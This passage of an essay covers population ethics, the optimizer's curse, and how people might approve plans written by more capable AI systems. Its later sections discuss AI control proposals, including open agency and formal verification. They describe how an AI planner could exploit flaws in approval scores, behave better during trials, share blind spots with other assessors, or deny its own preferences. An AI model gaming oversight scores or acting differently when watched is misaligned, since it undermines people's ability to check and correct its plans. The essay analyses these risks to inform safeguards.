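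Rejecting every plan that conflicts with people's present values would be too strict. Adults who learn to read often come to care about things they once thought pointless, and few people would call that manipulation. A drug that produced contentment seems different because it would bypass a person's judgement, whereas a new reader acquires reasons she can examine and reject. Nobody can tell from a score of 77.5 which kind of change occurred, so someone has to examine how the plan changes people as well as how they feel afterwards.

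### People who exist under only one option

Most people would never have existed if their parents had conceived a month earlier or later. A policy that changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children will therefore change who is born, and after a few centuries the population may consist entirely of people who would not otherwise have existed.

Derek Parfit's *The Further Future* (1983) describes a community that chooses a Risky Policy over a Safe one. Much later, a catastrophe resulting from that choice kills thousands of people. Their lives were well worth living until then, and they would never have been born under the Safe Policy. The non-identity problem is that the choice seems plainly wrong even though it seems to be worse for none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a similar case of Parfit's, in which a community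 uses up its resources to live slightly better for two centuries, at the expense of later people who owe their existence to that choice.

Neither willingness to pay nor the value of a statistical life can deal with these cases, because both require a person who exists with or without the change. In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) hold that people who don't exist have no interests or preferences, so it makes no sense to say that someone gains by being brought into existence.

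If an analyst ignored this and consulted the people each policy would produce, each group might offer almost everything it owned to have had its own policy chosen, whether Safe or Risky. Every option would then show an enormous surplus over the others, and the analyst could not rank them.

When both futures contain the same number of people, an analyst can ignore who they are and compare how well they live. That comparison is enough to reject the Risky Policy if its later harm outweighs its slight early gains. Parfit says in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that the hardest questions arise when the numbers differ.

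### Can analysts ignore the numbers?

Cost-benefit analysts usually count changes in population as neither benefits nor costs, as Broome explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Population* (2000). In *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996), he notes that when economists value saving a young woman's life, they almost never count the children she would go on to have. Many people share the underlying intuition that making existing people happier is good, but that adding happy people to the population is neither good nor bad.

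Broome shows why this intuition fails in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*. The intuition is that adding a person with a good life is neutral. If this means that the world with her is exactly as good as the world without her, then a world where she has a very good life and a world where she has a merely decent one must be equally good, since both are as good as the world without her. But the first world is better, because it is better for her and the same for everyone else.

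One could say instead that a world with her is neither better nor worse than a world without her, and not equally good either. This is the incomparability that philosophers have suggested for careers in law and music, and it leads to a different problem. Compare three worlds:

- In A, a man lives to 80 and a certain woman never exists.
- In B, he lives to 80 and she has a barely decent life.
- In C, he dies at 60 and she has a much better life than in B.

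Suppose her gain between B and C is large enough to make C better than B. Adding her was neutral, so B is not worse than A, and therefore neither is C. Yet the only differences between A and C are that a man loses twenty years and she is added, which is supposedly neutral. The neutral change has cancelled a serious harm, and Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy.

Broome cites an estimate that climate change will kill about 7 million people a year by 2100 on a pessimistic path, against 1.5 million if countries make moderate efforts to limit it. Warming will also change how many people are ever born, because it will kill some people before they have children and force others to migrate. Broome expects this effect to be large, since a change in the size of one generation changes the size of every later one. If a change in numbers can cancel harms, climate change may not be bad at all.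 Broome finds this absurd and rejects the intuition. He concludes that there can be at most one level of lifetime well-being at which adding a person is neutral, though he allows that this level may be very vague.

### Three rules and one family

Analysts who count population changes need a rule for comparing populations of different sizes. The total rule adds up everyone's lifetime well-being, with zero for a life no better than having no experiences at all. The average rule divides the total by the number of people. A critical-level rule chooses a fixed level α and adds up how far each person is above or below it:

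V = (u₁ − α) + (u₂ − α) + … + (uₙ − α)

*The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) compares the rules using Parfit's example of a family. A parent has a disabled child whose life will be at level 0 without extra help. The parent can spend the family's resources on that child, or have a second child and spend them on the second.

| | Parent | First child | Second child | Total | Average | Critical level of 2 |
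|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the first child | 6 | 5 | none | 11 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Have a second child | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 6 |

The total rule favours having the second child, and the other two favour helping the first. The critical-level rule would also favour having the second child if α were below 1. These results would be the same if each entry stood for a billion people.

A defect of the average rule is that the parent's choice can depend on how well long-dead people lived. The family might count everyone who ever lived, including the ancient Greek mathematician Euclid. If his lifetime well-being was 4, the averages are 5 and 4, and the parent should help the first child. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, and the parent should have the second child. Blackorby and colleagues think that the long dead should make no difference. They give a similar example of settlers on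 a distant planet who have lost contact with Earth forever. Under the average rule, the settlers would need to know how well people on Earth were living before they could choose their own policy.

The total rule leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total of one trillion, so two trillion people at level 1, with lives barely worth living, would be better. With α at 2, each of those two trillion lives counts as −1, and the conclusion no longer follows. But a positive critical level also has an unpleasant result. With α at 30, one person at −30 scores −60 and four people at 10 score −80, so the rule ranks one miserable life above four that are worth living. Blackorby and colleagues accept this and defend positive critical levels. They also prove that no rule meeting their basic conditions can at once avoid both results, never count adding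 a miserable life as an improvement, and ignore the well-being of people whom the choice doesn't affect.

A positive critical level does not imply that anyone should be killed. With α at 2, two people with lifetime well-being of 4 and 1 have a total score of 1. If the second person died early and her lifetime well-being fell to 0, the total would fall to 0, because the rule covers everyone who ever lives, including her. But under the rule it would be better not to create her, since the first person alone would score 2.

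The choice of rule also affects what doubling lifespan is worth. If the Earth can support only so many people at once, longer lives leave room for fewer births. The choice might be between 100 people who each live 80 years and 50 who each live 160, with every year adding one unit of well-being. Total well-being is 8,000 either way, so the two societies are equally good under the total rule. Average well-being rises from 80 to 160, and with α at 40, the score rises from 4,000 to 6,000. Whether the longer-lived society is better therefore depends on which rule is used, and surveys of willingness to pay can't settle that.

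### Is it only a matter of degree?

A defender can reply that governments already value people they can't consult. *Philosophy protects the climate* (Broome, 2025) recounts how the Stern Review, Britain's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, compared the present cost of cutting emissions with estimated benefits up to 200 years away. The trustees of America's Social Security system publish 75-year projections with explicit assumptions about births, deaths and wages. On this view, a plan that changed people would need more assumptions of the same sort, and analysts could publish them for others to challenge. For example, because the EPA had set out the method behind its climate estimates, Broome could object that they value a life in a rich country far above one in a poor country.

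This reply works well when the future people resemble us. They will want to be free of hunger and disease, and an analyst can make reasonable guesses about their incomes. It also works when a plan does well on both old and new values, because nobody has to choose between them. The woman of 40 would have no difficulty with a plan she rated at 70 now and 90 later. For population, analysts can report the critical level at which the ranking changes. In Parfit's family that level is 1, and a reader confident that the right level is higher can ignore the rest of the dispute.

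The precedents offer less help with harder questions, such as whether it is good for more people to exist. Governments forecast births to plan pension spending, without judging whether those people's existence is good. Climate economists value future people's well-being but usually ignore how a policy changes the number of people. Heavy discounting makes those effects look small, but Broome points out that if well-being mattered less the later it came, the thousands of deaths in Caesar's Gallic Wars would be a greater loss than the millions in the two World Wars. He sees more hope in the idea that changes in population are good or bad but governments have no duty to bring about the good ones. That might justify leaving population out of a decision, but as a moral limit on the calculation rather than one of its assumptions.

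Pension policy also has a safeguard that a plan to change people might remove. If forecasters overestimate births, the shortfall appears within a few decades, and people who still want adequate pensions can raise contributions. But if a plan changes people's values in a way we would regret, the people reviewing it later will have the new values and may see nothing to correct.

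## Could a plan written by a more capable AI be approved this way?

NICE's committee could judge Enhertu without being able to design it, because a trial had measured how long patients lived. Two proposals for safer AI would have people judge plans in a broadly similar way. Both separate writing a plan from deciding whether to adopt it, so that a system with bad aims or bad judgement can't act on its ideas without approval.

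Eric Drexler, writing from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, calls his version the open agency model. People give a goal to several AI systems, which produce many different plans. Other systems compare and criticise those plans, and people use the results to choose one. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline set by people, while independent monitors report on whether the plan needs changing. Drexler has in mind large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, which organisations already divide among planners, managers and auditors. He divides the work by role rather than ability, so a very capable AI system could fill any of the roles given to AI.

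David "davidad" Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* asks much more of people. With help from AI, they would build a formal model of the world that human experts understood as well as they understand existing science. They would also state, in the model's terms, what they want and which outcomes they cannot accept. An AI system would then search for a policy, and a checking program would have to prove that the policy kept the unacceptable outcomes unlikely. Another program would calculate how well each group of stakeholders did under the candidate policies and select a compromise. Finally, the stakeholders would read reports on that policy and on what would happen without it, then vote on whether to go ahead.

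Dalrymple called this an early draft, and in March 2024 he added that Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British research agency ARIA, had largely replaced it. Dalrymple's design includes scores. Drexler doesn't require a numerical score, but people choosing among hundreds of plans would need some way to rank them.

### The four steps with a better-informed planner

The first step is to describe the options. A drug committee can name the alternatives to a new drug because doctors already prescribe them. People judging an AI's plans may see only the alternatives it gives them. Suppose a planner offers plans worth £10 billion, £15 billion and £40 billion, and evaluators correctly pick the third. They can't tell that the planner left out a plan worth £60 billion. Using several planners would help, provided they don't all leave out the same plan.

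Predicting the effects is harder still. The Enhertu trial compared two groups of patients, but a new world economy can't be tested on half the world with the other half as a control group. Evaluators would have to rely on a model, and a proof about a model covers only what is in it. Dalrymple proposes using a range of models and requiring the plan to pass in every one. If a plan's chance of causing a famine is 0.1% in one model, 0.2% in another and 3% in a third, it fails a 1% limit. This is suitably cautious, but a plan that would cause a famine in a way none of the models includes could still pass.

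davidad expects that if one of his main assumptions is wrong, people will find out before deployment, and the project will be a flop and not a catastrophe. That is plausible if nobody can build the model or find the proof. It is less plausible if people finish the model and wrongly believe that it covers everything important.

The lawyer Jordan Ascher argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that agencies shouldn't use a model's output if checking it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. A government lawyer can check a claim that a rule is consistent with one court case, but would struggle to check that it is consistent with every relevant case. By this test, people could use an AI-designed vaccine, since they can find out whether vaccinated people fall ill less often without knowing how the system designed it.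 The test would rule out a forecast of how an entire economy will develop over fifty years.

At the valuing step, people may depend on the planner to explain what they are choosing between, and a one-sided explanation can change their answers. Drexler says people should be ready to reject poorly explained plans. This would remove some bad plans, but a clear explanation can also be wrong.

A planner that knew the approval threshold could design its plans to pass, as drug companies already do when they set their discounts to fit NICE's range. Even if the planner had no such aim, the scores of the chosen plans would tend to be too high, because people who pick the highest-scoring plans are more likely to pick ones whose scores are overestimates.

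### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. This is because the top option is likely to be one whose value the analyst overestimated.

The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all truly worth zero and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. The exaggeration grows with the number of options. If every plan is worth nothing and the errors have a standard deviation of £10 billion, the results are as follows.

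| Plans compared | Average score of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | £0 |
| 3 | £8.5 billion |
| 10 | £15 billion |
| 100 | £25 billion |
| 1,000 | £32 billion |

Even a committee that compares only three drugs should expect the highest score to be too high, by almost as much as the typical error in a single estimate. An AI system could generate thousands of plans in an afternoon, which would make the overestimate about four times as large. The highest-scoring plan could then pass a cost-benefit test by a wide margin even if all the plans were worthless.

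Real plans differ in value, which makes the problem less severe. Smith and Winkler (2007) later had to correct some of the simulated figures in their own paper, but still found that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy, a Bayesian adjustment that they describe as disciplined scepticism. In its usual form, suppose that the true values of plans have an average of μ and a standard deviation of τ, and that the errors have a standard deviation of *s*. The best guess at the true value of a plan that scores *y* is then

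μ + b(y − μ), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²)

If μ is zero and both τ and *s* are £10 billion, *b* is 0.5. The highest-scoring of ten plans then has an average score of about £22 billion and an average true value of about £11 billion. With 1,000 plans, those averages rise to about £46 billion and £23 billion. Searching more widely therefore still finds better plans, but evaluators should halve the scores before comparing them with a threshold.

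The adjustment can also change which plan ranks highest. Analysts will usually be less sure about an unfamiliar plan, so choosing by the raw score favours the plans that people understand least. Suppose the errors for unfamiliar plans have a standard deviation of £30 billion, which makes *b* 0.1. An unfamiliar plan that scores £90 billion is then probably worth about £9 billion, while a familiar one that scores £30 billion is probably worth about £15 billion.

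Researchers have begun to apply this kind of correction to searches run by AI. *SAGE* (2026), on an AI-guided search for better prompts, reports an apparent total gain of 29.4% but warns that selecting the highest-scoring options inflated this figure. The correction is substantial because the measurement noise was larger than the real differences between the options. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to pick the best option or to know how good the chosen one is. Approving a plan against a threshold requires knowing how good that plan is.

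### A planner that searches for errors

The adjustment assumes that the errors are due to chance. A planner that searches for high scores can find errors systematically, because its search favors anything that raises the score, including a mistake in how people calculate it.

Suppose a flaw in the score adds £1 trillion to one possible plan in a million. Evaluators who tested the score on 1,000 random plans would miss the flaw 99.9% of the time and might conclude that typical errors were about £10 billion. A capable planner could pick out one of the overvalued plans. The adjustment above would cut that plan's score to £500 billion, still far above the others.

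Such flaws can be simple omissions. If analysts have priced cleaner air but not cleaner rivers, a plan that moves £15 billion of damage from the air to the rivers will score £15 billion more and make nobody better off. A planner can arrive at such a plan just by maximising the score, without intending to deceive anyone. Drug companies also make choices that favour their products, but their analysts work with one product and a few dozen assumptions, and NICE's assessors are about as skilled as those analysts.

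A commenter on davidad's post made the same point about proofs, writing that a system able to find the policy is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". As a partial defence, some of the proposal's AI tools would look for futures that people would probably hate even though those futures satisfy everything people have written down. People could then correct their stated preferences before the planner used them. This seems one of the best ideas in either proposal, but it works only if those tools are about as good at finding flaws as the planner is, and if people can recognise a bad future from a description.

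### Could AI systems supply the valuations?

Asking people what they value is slow, and their answers can be inconsistent. A language model can answer thousands of questions about trade-offs in a day, so someone will be tempted to use its answers instead.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have consistent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, then gave each outcome a score, fitted to best predict the choices. The largest models rarely contradicted themselves. They preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes that the researchers checked.

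But consistent values can still be bad. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own well-being, measured in QALYs, above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues say the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

The exact exchange rates depend on how the researchers calculated them. They assumed that the value of saving *N* lives in a given country follows the curve

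U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country. On this curve, saving two million people instead of one million adds no more value than saving two people instead of one. The curve often fitted the models' choices very well, but a regulator who used it would care far too little about large disasters. The exchange rate between two countries' lives can also change with the number of lives, unless *a* is the same for both.

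*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such exchange rates stay the same when a model is doing different tasks. Five models chose between pairs of outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, and saving a life still ranked above receiving money. But the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest for the median pair of outcomes, and 1.89 times the lowest for money and human lives. A model whose choices implied a value of $10 million per life in one setting might therefore imply nearly $19 million in another.

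Human valuations aren't stable either. The wage studies the EPA relies on give an average value about 1.9 times that of its surveys. This makes the models look less unusual, though economists can at least say why wages and surveys might differ. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a new task changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what its readers expect. They also didn't test legal or research writing, which is closer to a regulator's work.

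A model's values of time are easier to compare with people's. In Yan, Liu and Yin's *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025), GPT-4o repeatedly ranked 13 driving options that differed in cost, time and whether there were lorries on the road. Its choices implied that an hour of travel was worth $7.92 on average, within the range of $6.02 to $10.56 found in a study of people that used the same options. But its answers varied less with income than people's do. The implied value was $6.74 when GPT-4o was told that the driver earned $15 an hour, and only $8.77 when the driver earned $50. Some planners might welcome this, because valuing everyone's time more equally stops roads from favouring the rich. But it would be an accident of the model's training, and officials who can defend the choice should be the ones to make it.

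*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models what payment a person should accept for an appointment delayed by an hour, changing only the person's country. All five gave the highest figures to Europeans, and Africans got the lowest on average. GLM-5.2 averaged $6.30 for Europeans and $1.10 for Africans, so a planner using its figures would value 1,000 hours saved in Europe the same as about 5,700 hours saved in Africa. Mistral Large 3's answers varied between countries in a sensible-looking way under two wordings of the question, but under a third wording it answered $25, the highest amount on offer, for all 193 countries.

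People could instead train a model to copy human values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match a simulated citizens' assembly, in which language models played citizens with profiles drawn from census data. The share of the assembly's majority preferences that the model predicted correctly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that developers can change a model's valuations, but not that the new ones are what the public wants. It would be more sensible to use models to draft surveys and predict the results, which researchers can then check against real people's answers.

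### Agencies already draft with language models

Governments have started to use AI for approval paperwork, mostly to draft it. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told colleagues, "We want good enough." A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. His demonstration produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text of the regulation, according to one person who was there. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

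Environmental reviews are closer to economic analysis because they predict a project's effects. *PNNL, OpenAI Partner on DraftNEPABench to Advance Environmental Review Drafting* (Edwards, 2026) describes how a US national laboratory and OpenAI use 102 cases from 19 agencies to test whether AI agents can draft sections of environmental impact statements.

These systems already strain the people who check their work, though they are not the more capable planners Drexler and Dalrymple have in mind. The Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including over 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office. If a draft takes 20 minutes to produce and a week to check, one official can check about 50 a year, however many the software writes. Ascher concludes that human capacity for review should limit how much agencies use AI, and warns that reviewers may otherwise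 approve drafts without really reading them.

Outsiders have little chance of catching what reviewers miss. The law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies don't say which rules they wrote with AI (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Since AI-written text can pass undetected, people who might want to challenge such rules don't know which ones they are. Newhouse reports similar concerns that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend (*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026).

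A court has already ruled against officials who adopted a model's judgements wholesale. Ascher's *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026) reports that two members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They used its answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026 the court found the cancellations unconstitutional. It rejected the argument that ChatGPT was responsible, because officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers.

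That ruling is consistent with *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026), which recommends that a named person answer for each decision to which a model contributes. This is a good rule when the person can check the work. If nobody can, it identifies someone to blame but doesn't improve the decision.

### Safeguards that could carry over

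Independent assessment is the most obvious thing to borrow from NICE, which had academics review the company's figures for Enhertu. Drexler's critics and monitors would do a similar job.

Independence is harder to arrange between AI systems. If each of five assessors has a 20% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000 if they fail independently, but 1 in 5 if they share a blind spot. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger, and suspect this is because developers train them on much the same data. Models from five companies may therefore provide much less protection than five independent assessors would. Developers could train some assessors on different data and reward them for finding faults, and people could measure how often the assessors miss the same planted error.

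If officials published their assumptions, outsiders could redo the calculation, as they can with most cost-benefit analyses. For an AI's plan, officials should also publish the instructions they gave the AI and the number of plans they discarded. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a plan with a score of £32 billion was the only one considered or the best of 1,000.

People could also set limits that apply however high a plan scores overall. davidad suggests guaranteeing everyone enough resources for at least their previous standard of living, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive already refuses most activities above a fixed risk of death. But a planner that maximises a score will impose risks right up to the limit whenever that raises the score. If the only rule were that nobody may face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, a plan could expose all of Britain's nearly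 70 million people to that risk and kill almost 7,000 a year. Regulators would also need to limit total deaths and keep the duty to reduce risks further where reasonably possible.

NICE can also approve a treatment provisionally. Under managed access, the NHS pays for a promising drug for a limited period, normally up to five years, while doctors and the company collect data on the questions that worried the committee. NICE then decides again. If it rejects the drug, new patients can't start it, though those already taking it can usually continue.

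A government could try an AI's plan in one region on the same terms. Suppose a national plan is equally likely to bring £100 billion of benefit or £150 billion of harm. Adopting it everywhere has an expected value of −£25 billion. Trying it first on 1% of the country risks £1.5 billion. If the trial always exposes a bad plan, the expected value rises to about £49 billion, ignoring the cost of delay. If it exposes a bad plan only one time in five, the expected value is about −£10 billion. The expected value is positive only if the trial would expose a bad plan more than about a third of the time.

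A trial could easily miss harms that appear only after decades, or only when everyone has adopted the plan. An AI system carrying out the plan might also behave better because it is in a trial, which a drug can't do.

Small, reversible steps reduce the damage from a mistake, and both proposals use something like them. Drexler would revise plans as results came in, and Dalrymple would put a time limit on the main policy, perhaps a few decades. It would be fairly easy to stop using a new way of scheduling trains, but much harder to stop a plan that people had come to depend on for food or income. Before approving each step, evaluators could ask how it would be stopped and what that would cost. They could also keep paying for the old system until they know they won't need it.

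### How much protection would they give?

Anyone who rejects these safeguards needs to propose an alternative. Without a score or a rule, people would judge a plan by reading about it and discussing it, quite possibly with the system that wrote it, and a more capable system might be able to persuade them of almost anything. Even imperfect safeguards are better than that, because limits and tests chosen before people see the plan are harder to argue away, and different safeguards can catch different mistakes. For instance, a trial can expose an error in the model, and a limit on deaths can block a plan that exploits an error in the prices.

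The case against relying on these methods is that they work today under conditions a much more capable planner might remove. NICE's assessors understand drug trials as well as the companies do. They assess many drugs, so the committee can learn from its mistakes, and a bad decision harms some patients without destroying the NHS. With a plan for a whole civilisation, there would be no series of similar cases to learn from, and the plan might change the institutions that were supposed to stop it. Passing all the tests could then be dangerous in itself, because it would give people a reason to stop looking for problems.

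These arguments apply to different plans. People could measure most of the important harms of a new factory or vaccine themselves, while they could still stop, so the safeguards could justify approval even if nobody understood the design. For a plan to remake an economy, people would have to trust the model about most of the important effects, and safeguards that were good at catching ordinary mistakes might do little against a planner that had found unusual ones.
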